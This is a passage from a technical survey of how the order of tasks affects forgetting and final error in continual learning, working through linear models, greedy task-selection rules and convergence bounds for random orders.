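| Split CIFAR-100 | TRGP+ | 75.31 | +0.13 | 75.2 |

TRGP+ has the higher final accuracy on both benchmarks, by 0.41 and 0.85 points. But its just-learned accuracy is almost the same as TRGP's, so nearly all of the improvement comes from less forgetting. The argument for favouring recent tasks was that it would help the model learn new ones, and these figures hardly support that. Lin and colleagues say the change also improves backward transfer, because it keeps the new weights closer to those of highly correlated old tasks. The gains are small, and they report no spread across runs. The experiment also kept the task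 order fixed, so it tests how a method should use old tasks, not how to order them.

Cao and colleagues varied the task order. They trained small networks on six tasks, two of which were similar, in a single pass with 2,000 examples per task. The two similar tasks had the same classes in Split CIFAR-100 and the same pixel shuffle in permuted MNIST, but different training images. One came first, and the other came one, three or five tasks later.

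When the gap grew from one step to five, final accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.6% on permuted MNIST and from 23.6% to 21.7% on Split CIFAR-100. Under the identity, the two drops have different causes. On Split CIFAR-100, mean just-learned accuracy barely changed (21.9% and 22.1%), and the whole loss came from worse backward transfer. On permuted MNIST, about three quarters of the loss came from lower just-learned accuracy.

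The final-error rule predicts the opposite. The two similar tasks have the smallest total distances, so moving one of them to the end should lower the final error. The rule assumes that the model fits every task exactly, which these networks did not do in one pass, and that all tasks share the same input distribution. A failure of either assumption could explain the result. The drops are under two points, averaged over five random starts, but they appear on both benchmarks.

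### Errors during training

Regret counts the mistakes a model makes on a new task before training on it, which final error and forgetting leave out. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) defines regret in its setting as the average error of the current weights on the next task.

Regret and forgetting can differ enormously. In a jointly solvable linear problem, average regret shrinks as the sequence grows, whatever the order. The argument takes three steps:

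1. The move to the nearest perfect fit is perpendicular to the line from the new weights to the shared solution, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance to the shared solution falls by the squared length of the move.
2. The squared lengths of all the moves therefore add up to no more than the squared distance at the start.
3. The error on a task just before training is at most a constant times the squared length of the move that removes it. Over k tasks, the average of these errors cannot exceed a constant divided by k.

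Low average error on new tasks does not guarantee low forgetting, so judging a model only by its performance on the next task can be misleading. Evron and colleagues (2022) constructed sequences in which neighbouring tasks are similar, but most tasks lie close to the first and nearly at right angles to the last. The model sees each task once. As the sequence gets longer, the average error on new tasks approaches zero while forgetting approaches its maximum.

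Tsipory and colleagues conclude that the better order depends on the aim. Putting similar tasks next to each other often lowers regret, because the weights that fit one task nearly fit the next. For the average error over all tasks at the end, their findings favour dissimilar neighbours. In the linear model of Lin and colleagues, the advantage of alternation depends on learning the tasks less well. The case for dissimilar neighbours that Tsipory and colleagues make does not depend on this, because forgetting and final error are equivalent under their assumptions.

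In that linear model, regret is also lower when neighbouring tasks are similar. Training on a task multiplies the model's error on it by r and adds a fixed amount for noise, so the errors just after training are lowest in exactly the orders where the errors just before training are lowest. In the four-task example with r = 0.5, the errors before training total 1.625D for ABAB, 1.5D for ABBA and 1.125D for AABB, counting only the distance terms. Of the two models, only Tsipory and colleagues' model gives a lower final error when neighbours are dissimilar. In their setting, tasks can constrain different directions in the space of weights, and a dissimilar task can correct more of the remaining error. With the random inputs of Lin and colleagues, every task constrains the same share of the directions on average.

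### Which measure suits which use

Regret matters when a system has to act while it is still learning, such as a forecasting model in a car that enters a new type of road before the model has been trained on it. Tsipory and colleagues give decision-making as the typical case for placing similar tasks next to each other. Final error matters when people will use the model on all the tasks, but only after it has trained on the whole sequence. Tsipory and colleagues put curriculum and multitask learning in this second category.

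Just-learned error is the right measure when developers can save a copy of the model after each task and use that copy for the task. Only forward transfer matters then, because later forgetting doesn't affect the saved copies. Tsipory and colleagues point to two earlier studies that trained a separate model for each task and found that placing similar tasks next to each other worked best. They regard those results as complementary to their own.

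Forgetting is most informative when the just-learned error is already fixed. For example, a developer who adapts a finished model may need to know how much of its safety training survives. The model starts with the same safety performance whatever the order of the later tasks, so the order that forgets least also gives the best final performance on that measure. When the order can change how well the model learns the tasks, a forgetting score should be reported with the just-learned or final errors.

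## Learning the least typical tasks first and the most typical last

In Lin and colleagues' linear model, the inputs follow the same distribution in every task, and alternating between two equal categories of task reduces forgetting without improving the final model. In Li and Hiratani's linear model, the inputs differ from task to task. Their model fits each task perfectly when it learns it, so any order that reduces forgetting also gives a better final model.

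They derived two rules from it: learn the least typical tasks first and the most typical last, and place dissimilar tasks next to each other. A task is typical if its total similarity to the other tasks is high. The second rule matches Lin and colleagues' advice for reducing forgetting. The first resembles their rule for reducing final error, which also puts the most dissimilar task first.

### Hidden factors behind inputs and outputs

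In this model, each task's data are generated from a short list of hidden numbers, s, which are independent and normally distributed. A matrix A turns them into the network's inputs, x = As, and a matrix B turns them into the correct outputs, y = Bs. With photographs, for instance, s might describe an object's shape and size, A how these appear in the pixels, and B how they determine the label. Each task has its own A and B. The network is a single weight matrix W with output Wx.

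Li and Hiratani choose the entries of A and B at random, but with correlations between tasks. Two matrices hold these correlations:

- C_in(i, j) is the similarity of the inputs of tasks i and j. At 1 the same hidden numbers produce the same inputs in both tasks, and at 0 the two sets of inputs are unrelated.
- C_out(i, j) is the similarity of the outputs. At 1 the same hidden numbers require the same answer in both tasks.

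The inputs greatly outnumber the hidden factors (3,000 to 30 in the simulations), so each task uses only a small part of the space of possible inputs. One set of weights can therefore fit all the tasks at once, as in the work of Tsipory and colleagues, unless the input matrix A of one task is a combination of the others. The question is how close a single pass through the tasks gets to this joint solution.

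The model extends one that Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, solved for two tasks. Let a be their input similarity and b their output similarity, and let an untrained network have an error of 1 on each task. After the network has learned both tasks, its error on the earlier one is

a² × (a² − 2ab + 1)

If the outputs are identical (b = 1), this error equals a²(1 − a)². It is zero when the inputs are unrelated, because the tasks don't interfere, and zero when the inputs are identical, because the tasks are the same. It peaks at 0.0625 when a is 0.5. If the inputs are identical and the outputs unrelated, the error is 2, twice that of an untrained network. Learning the earlier task also reduces the initial error on the later one by a(2b − a), so it increases that error when a is more than twice b. Similar inputs with dissimilar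 outputs are therefore harmful, while dissimilar inputs with similar outputs do little harm.

Swapping the two tasks changes nothing in these formulas, so order starts to matter only with three tasks.

### The formula for final error

For any number of tasks, Li and Hiratani prove that the expected final error is

‖C_out^(1/2) × (I − (I + U)^(−1) × C_in)‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, I is the identity matrix, and U is a copy of C_in with zeros on and below the diagonal. The final error here is a sum over the tasks, not an average. The formula holds when the inputs greatly outnumber the hidden factors. For randomly chosen similarity matrices, its predictions closely matched the errors of networks trained by gradient descent.

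The rows and columns of C_in follow the order of learning, so row i of U lists how similar task i is to each task after it. U contains only half of C_in, and reordering the tasks changes which similarities fall in that half. If the formula contained only the full matrices, reordering the tasks would shuffle the rows and columns of the result and leave the sum of squares unchanged. Korte and colleagues note that experimenters cannot cleanly vary order and similarity independently. One reason is that, in the formula, the effect of a given similarity depends on where the two tasks come in the order.

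### Three tasks in a chain

Suppose tasks A, B and C form a chain in which B is similar to both others. The input similarity is 0.5 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.25 for A and C, and all three have identical outputs. The formula then reduces to simple bookkeeping, because the network's output on each task is always some multiple of the correct output. For the order A, B, C:

1. Training on A makes the output on A correct, a multiple of 1. On B the network gives 0.5 of the correct output, and on C it gives 0.25.
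2. On B the output is 0.5 short, so training adds a correction of 0.5. Half of this carries over to A, which rises to 1.25, and half to C, which rises to 0.5.
3. On C the output is again 0.5 short, so training adds another correction of 0.5. A quarter of this carries over to A, which ends at 1.375, and half to B, which ends at 1.25.

The error on each task is the squared distance of its multiple from 1. That gives 0.375² = 0.141 for A, 0.25² = 0.0625 for B and 0 for C, a total of 0.203. In general, the correction for task j is

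h(j) = 1 − the sum over earlier tasks i of h(i) × C_in(i, j)

and the final error on task i is the square of the sum, over later tasks j, of h(j) × C_in(i, j).

| Order | Corrections, in order | Final multiple on A | On B | On C | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.375 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.203 |
| B, A, C | 1, 0.5, 0.375 | 1.094 | 1.4375 | 1 | 0.200 |
| A, C, B | 1, 0.75, 0.125 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.0625 | 0.066 |

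The other three orders give the same errors, since A and C are interchangeable. An untrained network would have a total error of 3, so training in any order removes most of the error, but the best order leaves a third as much as the others.

B is the most typical task. When it comes last, the network has already learned most of it from A and C and needs a correction of only 0.125. B's inputs overlap heavily with those of A and C, but such a small correction causes little forgetting of either. When B comes first, the corrections for A and C both carry over to it at half strength.

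The dissimilarity of neighbouring tasks does not fully explain the result. If the distance between two tasks is 1 minus their similarity, the steps in B, A, C and in A, C, B both add up to 1.25, compared with 1 for A, B, C. The first two orders are the reverse of each other once A and C are swapped, yet the error is 0.200 for B, A, C and 0.066 for A, C, B.

The order A, C, B gives the best final model but also the highest regret. The error on a task just before training on it is the square of its correction. Summed over the second and third tasks, this error is 0.578 for A, C, B; 0.5 for A, B, C; and 0.391 for B, A, C.

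### Splitting the effect of order in two

Li and Hiratani mapped the best order of three tasks for every possible combination of similarities, and it varied in complicated ways. To find general rules, they assumed that all tasks have identical outputs and that each pair's input similarity is an average m plus a small deviation. The final error is then approximately a constant plus the sum over all pairs of the pair's deviation times a coefficient G(i, j). As in the model of Lin and colleagues, the coefficient depends only on the two tasks' positions in the order, i and j, with i before j.

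Write T for the number of tasks, u for 1 − m and K for (3 − m)/(2 − m). The coefficient is the sum of two parts:

- position part = 2 × [K × u^(i+j−1) − u^(T+i−1) − u^(T+j−1)]
- gap part = −2 × [1 − u^T × (mT/u + K)] × u^(T−(j−i))

(The printed theorem leaves out the factor of 2 that appears in its proof. This changes neither the signs nor the ranking of orders.)

A positive coefficient means that making the two tasks more similar raises the final error, and a negative one means that it lowers the error. For seven tasks with an average similarity of 0.3, three of the coefficients are:

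| Positions of the two tasks | Position part | Gap part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.276 | −0.146 | 1.130 |
| 6 and 7 | −0.003 | −0.146 | −0.149 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.078 | −0.871 | −0.793 |

Similarity between the first two tasks is costly, while similarity between the first and the last is useful.

If m is between 0 and 1, the position part shrinks when either task moves later, so pairs of dissimilar tasks should come early and pairs of similar tasks late. Li and Hiratani turn this into a rule that adds up each task's similarities to all the others and orders the tasks from the lowest total to the highest. The argument resembles the one behind the final-error rule of Lin and colleagues. Part of the sum multiplies each task's total similarity by a factor, u^i, that falls with its position i, so the largest totals should get the latest positions. The rest of the sum depends on individual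 pairs, and the rule does not necessarily minimise it.

Tsipory and colleagues explain geometrically why it helps to end on a typical task. The weights that fit a task perfectly form a line or a higher-dimensional flat surface, and if the tasks can be solved jointly, all these surfaces meet at the joint solution. Training always ends on the surface of the last task. Suppose three tasks are lines that cross at one point, at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The middle line is the most typical task. From a point one unit along it, the squared distances to the other two lines are both 0.25. From a point one unit along an outer line, they are 0.25 and 0.75. Both points are equally far from the joint solution, but the one on the middle line has half the total error.

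The gap part depends only on how many steps separate the two tasks in the order. When its coefficient is negative, similarity between two tasks reduces the error, and the reduction grows with the number of steps between them. It is then best to place similar tasks far apart, so that neighbours are dissimilar. Li and Hiratani therefore recommend the longest-path order, which visits each task once and maximises the total dissimilarity between neighbours. Samuel Bell and Neil Lawrence had expected the shortest path to work best in their 2022 image experiments, but the longest did better. This part of the theory could explain why.

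Choosing the longest path is a simplification, because it counts only the distances between neighbouring tasks. It also doesn't favour either direction, because a path has the same length in reverse. Li and Hiratani report the average over both directions when they test this rule.

### When the two rules hold

The argument for learning the least typical tasks first assumes a positive average similarity. The argument for the longest path also needs enough tasks to make the gap part negative. The smallest sufficient number rises quickly as the average similarity falls:

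| Average input similarity m | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 18 |

With seven tasks, m must be above about 0.12. Below that, the gap part favours similar neighbours.

Li and Hiratani tested the rules on 1,000 randomly generated input-similarity matrices, with identical outputs across tasks. They trained linear networks on the resulting tasks by gradient descent and compared each rule with its opposite and with the average of 100 random orders. With seven tasks, learning the least typical first beat both the opposite order and the random average when the average similarity was large and positive, but not when it was small and positive. It also beat the opposite order more often when there were more tasks. The longest path did better than the shortest.

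They suggest that the gap part may explain the failure at small average similarity. The random matrices may also be too uneven for the approximation behind the rules. The approximation assumes that the similarities stay close to their average, but in these matrices they ranged from −1 to 1. When the average was near zero, many pairs were strongly similar and many others strongly opposed.

This rule can give the worst order even with only three tasks. Suppose A has a similarity of 0.5 with B and −0.5 with C, and B and C are unrelated, so the average similarity is zero. C is the least typical task and B the most typical, so the rule gives the order C, A, B. Its final error is 0.578, the highest of all six orders. The two orders that start with A have the lowest error, 0.25. Because A and C have a negative similarity, the network's output on A has the wrong sign after it learns C. Learning A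 then takes a correction of 1.5 instead of 1, and the larger correction makes the network forget more of C.

### Chains, rings and trees

To see how the rules work on larger sets, Li and Hiratani arranged tasks on simple graphs, where the similarity of two tasks is a number *a* raised to the number of steps between them. In a chain of five tasks, A to E, neighbours have similarity *a*, tasks two steps apart have *a*², and so on. They calculated the final error for all 120 orders.

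Learning the chain from one end to the other was consistently among the worst orders, whatever the value of a. A, C, E, D, B and A, E, C, D, B were among the best. The gap between the best and worst orders was roughly sevenfold. The bookkeeping from the three-task example gives these errors for a = 0.5:

| Order | How it relates to the rules | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, D, A, E | Most typical first | 0.677 |
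| A, B, C, D, E | Shortest path | 0.614 |
| B, D, A, E, C | Longest path, ending at the centre | 0.220 |
| A, E, D, B, C | Least typical first | 0.197 |
| C, E, A, D, B | Longest path, starting at the centre | 0.169 |
| A, C, E, D, B | Favoured by Li and Hiratani | 0.129 |
| A, E, C, D, B | Favoured by Li and Hiratani | 0.123 |

Each rule alone removes about two thirds or somewhat more of the error of the end-to-end order. The two favoured orders do better still, although they follow neither rule strictly. Both start at an end of the chain, where the least typical tasks are, and then jump to distant tasks, but they place C, the most typical task, second or third instead of last. The rules therefore help avoid bad orders but are less reliable for finding the best one. With five tasks, anyone who knows the similarities could instead calculate the formula for all 120 orders.

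In a ring, every task is equally typical, so only the longest-path rule can distinguish between orders. With five tasks and a = 0.5, the final error is 0.421 when the network learns the tasks in sequence around the ring. Skipping one task at every step, which gives the longest path, lowers the error to 0.234.

When the tasks form a tree, learning the leaves first and the tasks near the root later gave the lowest errors. The chain A, B, C is the smallest such tree, with B as the root, and its best order also puts the two leaves, A and C, first. When only the leaves are tasks, the best order switches back and forth between branches.

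Four leaves on two branches can be compared directly with the two-category example of Lin and colleagues. Suppose leaves on the same branch have a similarity of 0.5, leaves on different branches have a similarity of 0.25, and all outputs are identical. If A and B now stand for the branches, the final error is 0.314 for AABB, 0.232 for ABAB and 0.214 for ABBA. Alternating between branches (ABAB) leaves about a quarter less error than learning them in blocks (AABB), whereas all three orders have the same final error in the model of Lin and colleagues.

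The order ABBA does slightly better than ABAB, even though it places two similar tasks side by side. The benefit of separating similar tasks grows at an increasing rate with the gap between them, so one pair three steps apart and one adjacent pair do better than two pairs two steps apart. The longest-path rule does not account for this because it is based only on neighbouring tasks.

Li and Hiratani also simulated how the total error changes during training on the tree. The order that ended best had an above-average error at first. At around the fourth task, it overtook an order that had started out ahead but ended worse. The three-task chain has a similar reversal. The total error over all three tasks is 0.5 after training on B alone and 0.81 after training on A alone, because learning B helps more with the other tasks. But an order that starts with B can end no lower than 0.200, while A,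 C, B ends at 0.066. Choosing the task that reduces the total error most at each step would therefore miss the best order.

### How far the results reach

Both rules come from the case in which all tasks have identical outputs, and this assumption matters more than it may seem. Li and Hiratani's main formula covers any output similarity, so it can also give the errors for the chain A, B, C when the outputs are unrelated:

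| Order | Identical outputs | Unrelated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.203 | 0.578 |
| B, A, C | 0.200 | 0.657 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 | 0.660 |

When the outputs are unrelated, the best order becomes the worst, although the differences are much smaller. Overlap between inputs can then only do harm, and ending on B does the most harm because its inputs overlap most with those of the other tasks. If every pair of tasks has the same output similarity, the error interpolates linearly between the two columns, and A, C, B is best only when that similarity is above 0.375. Having typical inputs is therefore a reason to learn a task last only if the tasks' outputs are also reasonably similar.

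The tasks are also random. Li and Hiratani's expression for the weights after each task holds for any A and B, but their error formula is an average over random matrices with given correlations. Tsipory and colleagues call both this data model and that of Lin and colleagues restrictive. The formula also requires the number of tasks to be much smaller than the ratio of inputs to hidden factors, which was 100 in the simulations, so it does not cover a long sequence of tasks in a small network.

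The analysis assumes that the network is linear, trains on each task until the error stops falling, and learns each task only once. Li and Hiratani say they could easily drop the last assumption if the total number of tasks is small, and they leave incomplete training for future work. Both rules also held in their tests on nonlinear networks that classify images, where they estimated the similarity between tasks from how well a network trained on one task performs on another.

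Incomplete training could matter most for the task that the rule puts first. In the linear model, putting an unusual task first adds no training error, because the network always fits it perfectly. In the motion-forecasting experiments of Li and colleagues, the most distinct of four tasks was also the smallest, and learning it first gave by far the worst error immediately after training.

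## Choosing the next task by its current error

Both of Li and Hiratani's rules fix the whole order in advance, from a table of how similar each pair of tasks is. A developer can instead build the order one step at a time. After each task, they test the current model on the remaining tasks and pick the one on which it does worst, or the one that would move its weights furthest. Tsipory and colleagues studied such greedy orders in linear regression, where a single set of weights could solve all the tasks.

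### Learning a task as a projection

Because training moves the weights to the nearest perfect fit, it projects them onto the set of weights that solve the task. In 2022 Evron and colleagues used this fact to treat continual linear regression as a series of projections. Let w* be the joint solution, which lies in every task's solution set. By the same use of Pythagoras's theorem that limits regret, each step obeys

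‖new w − w*‖² = ‖old w − w*‖² − ‖new w − old w‖²

A long step is therefore good, and a task that the model already fits changes nothing.

Stefan Kaczmarz proposed the same procedure in 1937 for solving linear equations. His method takes one equation at a time and moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. A regression task with one example is a single equation, and a task with more examples is a block of them. Computed tomography relies on the method, and Yu and Diakonikolas mention that the first medical scanner used it (*Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, 2026). Mathematicians have studied the order of the equations for decades, and Tsipory and colleagues take their greedy rules from that work. However, a Kaczmarz solver usually goes through the equations many times, while a continual learner usually trains on each task once.

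### Two categories whose solution lines cross at 60 degrees

Suppose a model has two weights and its tasks fall into two categories, A and B. All A tasks share one solution line, all B tasks share another, and the lines cross at w* at an angle of 60 degrees. After the first task, the weights are at distance 1 from w*. Another task of the same category doesn't change the weights, because they already lie on its line. A task of the other category moves them to the other line and multiplies their distance from w* by cos 60°, which is 0.5.

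| Order | Changes of category | Final distance from w* | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 1 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| ABBA | 2 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| ABAB | 3 | 0.125 | 0.006 |

The last column is the average squared error over the four tasks, assuming each task has one example whose input vector has length 1. The squared error on a task is then the squared distance from the weights to that task's line. It is 0 for the two tasks in the last category and three quarters of the squared distance to w* for the other two.

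Unlike in the model of Lin and colleagues, alternation improves the final model here, since ABAB leaves a sixteenth of the error that AABB leaves. In their model, a second task of the same category brings fresh random inputs that correct the weights in new directions, while in the plane it only repeats what the model has already learned.

The size of the advantage depends on the angle. At 90 degrees, a single change of category takes the weights to w*, so all three orders end with no error. At 5 degrees, each change removes less than 1% of the squared distance to w*, but the final error is below 0.004 in every order, because a point far from w* on one line is still close to the other line. The error is largest at intermediate angles. For ABAB, it peaks at 0.053 at 30 degrees. A model can end far from the joint solution and still do well on every task, because the distance to w* only sets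 an upper limit on the error.

### Two rules for the next task

The maximum-distance rule picks the remaining task that would move the weights furthest. By the equation above, this task would also bring them closest to w* in one step. The maximum-residual rule picks the remaining task with the largest squared error, ‖Xw − y‖², where X holds the task's inputs, y its targets and w the current weights. In the planar example, both rules give ABAB.

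The rules can disagree because the error also depends on the scale of the inputs. Suppose task P has one example, with an input vector of length 10, and its solution set is 0.1 away from the current weights. Its squared error is (10 × 0.1)² = 1. Task Q also has one example, with an input vector of length 1, and its solution set is 0.8 away, so its squared error is (1 × 0.8)² = 0.64. The maximum-residual rule picks P, although learning Q would reduce the squared distance to w* by 64 times as much.

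Maximum residual requires much less computation, because it takes only one pass of each remaining task's data through the model, with no training. Maximum distance requires just as little when every task has a single example, because the length of the step is then the size of the error divided by the length of the input vector. For larger tasks, the direct method is to train a copy of the model on every remaining task before each choice and pick the task whose copy moves furthest. For 50 tasks, that means 50 + 49 + ... + 1 = 1,275 training runs instead of 50.

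Both greedy rules use the current weights, which depend on everything the model has learned so far, whereas the longest-path order adds up fixed distances between pairs of tasks. Under the greedy rules, the same task can therefore be the best successor to another at one point in training and a poor one later. Tsipory and colleagues relate the maximum-residual rule to an earlier task-selection heuristic by Ruvolo and Eaton.

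### Experiments with 50 tasks

Tsipory and colleagues generated 50 regression tasks with 10 examples each for a model with 100 weights, drawing all inputs from a normal distribution. They averaged the results over 10 sets of tasks. Under both greedy rules, the average error over all tasks fell faster than under a random order. Maximum distance did better than maximum residual at every model size and number of examples they tried on such data, though sometimes only slightly.

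A random order already does well on these tasks. Each task constrains 10 of the 100 directions, so on average it removes a tenth of the remaining squared distance, and about 0.5% (0.9^50) is left after 50 tasks. Greedy rules do better by using the inputs that were actually drawn to choose tasks that remove more. The formula of Lin and colleagues cannot show this gain because it averages over the random inputs, which gives every order the same expected error when all tasks have the same ideal weights, as they do here.

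The advantage grew when there were more tasks to choose from. It shrank in larger models with the same ratio of examples to weights, probably because 50 tasks then cover the possible directions more thinly.

Choosing the order helped less when the tasks were similar. In further experiments, the variance of the inputs was up to a million times larger in some directions than in others, which made the tasks much more alike. Every order then converged more slowly, and extra tasks hardly helped the greedy rules. With many examples per task, maximum residual did about as well as a random order. Tsipory and colleagues suspect the cause is the problem of scale that P and Q illustrate, in which training on the task with the largest error may barely change the weights.

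Their other main experiment used photographs from CIFAR-100. They paired the 100 classes at random to make 50 two-class classification tasks, which all shared the same outputs. The model was a linear probe, a linear classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-20 pretrained on CIFAR-100. They repeated the experiment with 25 random sets of tasks and measured average test accuracy over all 50 tasks.

Both greedy rules again beat random order, and this time they did equally well, but the benefit appeared only late in the sequence. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that greedy orders may tend to postpone typical tasks, which would fit Li and Hiratani's advice to put those tasks last.

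The maximum-residual rule still produced orders as good as before when the researchers estimated each remaining task's error from only 1% of its images, which is five per class or ten per task. Evaluating these images takes almost no compute compared with training, which ran for 40 passes over 1,000 images per task.

Two conditions limit what these results show about ordinary fine-tuning:

- **The network already knew the classes.** When the researchers pretrained it on half of the images and built the tasks from the other half, the results were similar but slightly weaker. With a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, a different set of ten classes, the greedy advantage was less pronounced. Training on all the tasks together also did poorly there, so no single setting of the probe's weights fitted them all well.
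- **Training included a penalty for moving away from the previous weights.** Without it, accuracy collapsed in every order. Greedy orders beat random ones at every strength of the penalty, and worked best with a weaker penalty than random orders did. In this experiment, then, a good order improved a method that already limited forgetting, and could not replace it.

### A guarantee for tasks that leave one direction free

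Tsipory and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the error after a greedy order. They normalise the average squared error so that it cannot exceed 1. Their best result covers tasks that each determine the weights in all but one direction, so that each task's solutions form a line. If the model learns T such tasks in maximum-distance order, the final error is at most 1/(eT), where e ≈ 2.718. For 50 tasks, this bound is about 0.7%.

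The proof has four steps:

1. Each new task multiplies the squared distance to w* by the squared cosine of the angle between the old line and the new one.
2. The rule always picks the line at the widest angle to the current one. The task that ends up last was available at every step, so each of these squared cosines is no larger than the squared cosine between the current line and the last line.
3. Let x be the average squared cosine between the T lines and the last one. The squared distance at the end is then at most x^T, and a share 1 − x of it counts as error, so the final error is at most (1 − x) × x^T.
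4. This expression never exceeds 1/(eT), whatever x is.

If the lines lie close together, the weights stay far from w* but the error is small. If the lines are spread out, the rule moves the weights in large jumps and their distance from w* shrinks quickly.

An order that ignores the angles can do very badly on the same tasks. For example, if the tasks are 90 lines in the plane at angles of 0, 1, 2, ..., 89 degrees, a model that learns them in that order makes 89 tiny steps and ends at 99% of its starting distance from w*, with an average error of 0.48. Under the maximum-distance rule, the model goes from 0 to 89 degrees and then back to 1 degree, which already brings the error below 0.001.

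The greedy rule does not always find the order that ends closest to w*. For tasks of this kind, Tsipory and colleagues prove that, with distances measured as fractions of the starting distance, the square of the greedy order's final distance is at most the best order's final distance. For example, if the best order ends at 1% of the starting distance, the greedy order ends at 10% or less.

### Task sets on which a single greedy pass fails

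No such guarantee holds when some tasks leave many directions free. For any model with d ≥ 30 weights, Tsipory and colleagues construct d − 1 jointly solvable tasks on which both greedy rules end with an error of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d). This bound is about 0.125 for 1,000 weights and 999 tasks, and it does not fall for longer sequences of this kind.

In this construction, the coordinates of w − w* are the errors in each weight. At the start, only the first weight is wrong, by 1. The tasks are numbered 2 to d. Task t requires every coordinate after the t-th to be zero, and it also fixes one combination of the first t coordinates. Task 2 therefore determines almost all of the weights, while the last tasks determine very little.

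Both rules learn the tasks in numerical order, and the damage builds up as follows:

- Learning task t makes coordinate t wrong by about 1/√d. All the earlier tasks needed that coordinate to be zero.
- The remaining tasks do not constrain coordinate t in this way, so their errors stay small. Tsipory and colleagues chose the tasks so that the next one in the sequence always has a slightly larger error than the rest.
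- At the end, coordinates 2 to d hold about a quarter of the starting squared distance. The average task needs about half of them to be zero, which gives an error of about 1/8.

The greedy rules compare only the remaining tasks, so errors on tasks already learned don't affect the choice. They also put the most demanding tasks first, when those tasks have little to correct. The reverse order would work well because task 2 would come last and reset coordinates 3 to d to zero, leaving an error of at most about 1/d, or 0.001 for 1,000 weights.

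A smaller construction with three weights shows the same weakness and is easier to picture. Half of the tasks have one of two nearly parallel lines as their solution set, and the other half have one of two planes. Each plane contains a line that runs between the two lines, so a plane is never the furthest set while tasks of both line types remain. The greedy rules alternate between the two lines until those tasks run out, and the error falls steadily. They then alternate between the two planes, which cross along a diagonal, and this pulls the weights toward the diagonal and away from the lines. The error rises again, and no line tasks remain to correct it. The final error is only about 0.00003, but it is the same whether the sequence has a few dozen tasks or 40 million.

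These task sets are artificial and unlikely to arise by chance, and greedy orders worked well in the experiments above. But the constructions prove that a low error on the remaining tasks does not guarantee a low error on the tasks already learned.

### Allowing repetition, or switching to a random order

If the model may return to earlier tasks, the greedy rule compares all tasks at every step, so the longest available step limits the error on every task, old or new. Tsipory and colleagues use this to prove that the error after k steps of the maximum-distance rule is at most about 19.2/(k + 1)^(1/3). They show that a greedy step can be longer than an earlier one only by a limited factor, so a long step late in training would mean that many earlier steps were fairly long too. But the squared lengths of all the steps add up to at most the squared distance at the start, so late steps have to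 be short.

The bound is weak in practice because it stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, for about the first 7,000 steps. In the regression experiments, repetition helped greedy orders and made random orders worse, but made little difference when the tasks were highly similar. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, letting the rule choose from all 50 tasks for 100 steps lowered accuracy and removed its advantage over random order. Tsipory and colleagues do not fully explain this result.

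Random orders avoid the failure even when no task is repeated. In a shuffled sequence, the tasks still to come are a random sample of all the tasks, so a model that does well on them probably does well on the earlier ones too. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* that, for random orders with or without repetition, the expected error after k tasks is at most 13/√k in the normalisation of Tsipory and colleagues.

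Tsipory and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid order. The learner picks tasks greedily while each step reduces the squared distance by at least a set threshold, then learns the remaining tasks in random order. The progress from the greedy steps makes up for leaving fewer tasks for the random phase. With a suitable threshold, any bound of the form C/T^α for single-pass random orders also holds for the hybrid, if the bound is small enough to be informative.

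For 999 tasks and the bound 13/√T, the threshold is about 0.19% of the starting squared distance. In the bad collection with 1,000 weights, the longest first step removes only 0.10%, so the hybrid would switch to random order immediately. However, the guarantee is loose. At 999 tasks it allows an error of 0.41, more than the 0.125 that the greedy rules leave, and it drops below 0.125 only after about 10,800 tasks.

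In the regression experiments, the hybrid did better than random order but worse than purely greedy order. The threshold in the proof also depends on the distance to w*, which nobody knows before training, so a developer would have to guess it.

### Faster rates for random orders

The bounds for random orders have improved quickly, mostly through work on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which updates the weights using one random sample at a time. In 2025 Evron and colleagues proved that fitting a whole linear task has the same effect as a single SGD step on a modified error, so results about SGD apply to continual learning. They obtained a bound of order 1/k^(1/4) that does not depend on model size. They also gave the first bound for random orders without repetition, proving that shuffling alone can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence.

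The bound of Attia and colleagues came next, and two further improvements followed in 2026. Dereziński and Dong (2026) reached order 1/k^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*. A few months later, they reached order 1/k in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Gemini Deep Think suggested a link to a branch of functional analysis, and ChatGPT Pro then found the proof.

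Their proof compares k random steps with k + 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the expected drop in squared distance from one more random step is the average squared distance from the weights to the tasks' solution sets. That average limits the error, so it is enough to show that the drop is small. Leaving out any one of k + 1 independent random steps gives, on average, the same result as k steps. The drop therefore equals the average effect of leaving out each step in turn. These effects add up to at most three times the starting squared distance, however long the sequence is, so the drop is at most 3/(k + 1) times that squared distance.

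The rate cannot improve further in general. On two tasks whose lines cross at an angle chosen for the length of the sequence, random and greedy orderings both leave an error of order 1/k. The table below compares the results with known constants.

| Order | Result for the normalised error | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, single pass (Tsipory and colleagues) | can stay above 1/8 − 1/(4d) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
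| Greedy with repetition (Tsipory and colleagues) | at most 19.2/(k + 1)^(1/3) | 4.1 | 0.89 |
| Random, with or without repetition (Attia and colleagues) | at most 13/√k | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Random with repetition (Dereziński and Dong) | at most 3/(k + 1) | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

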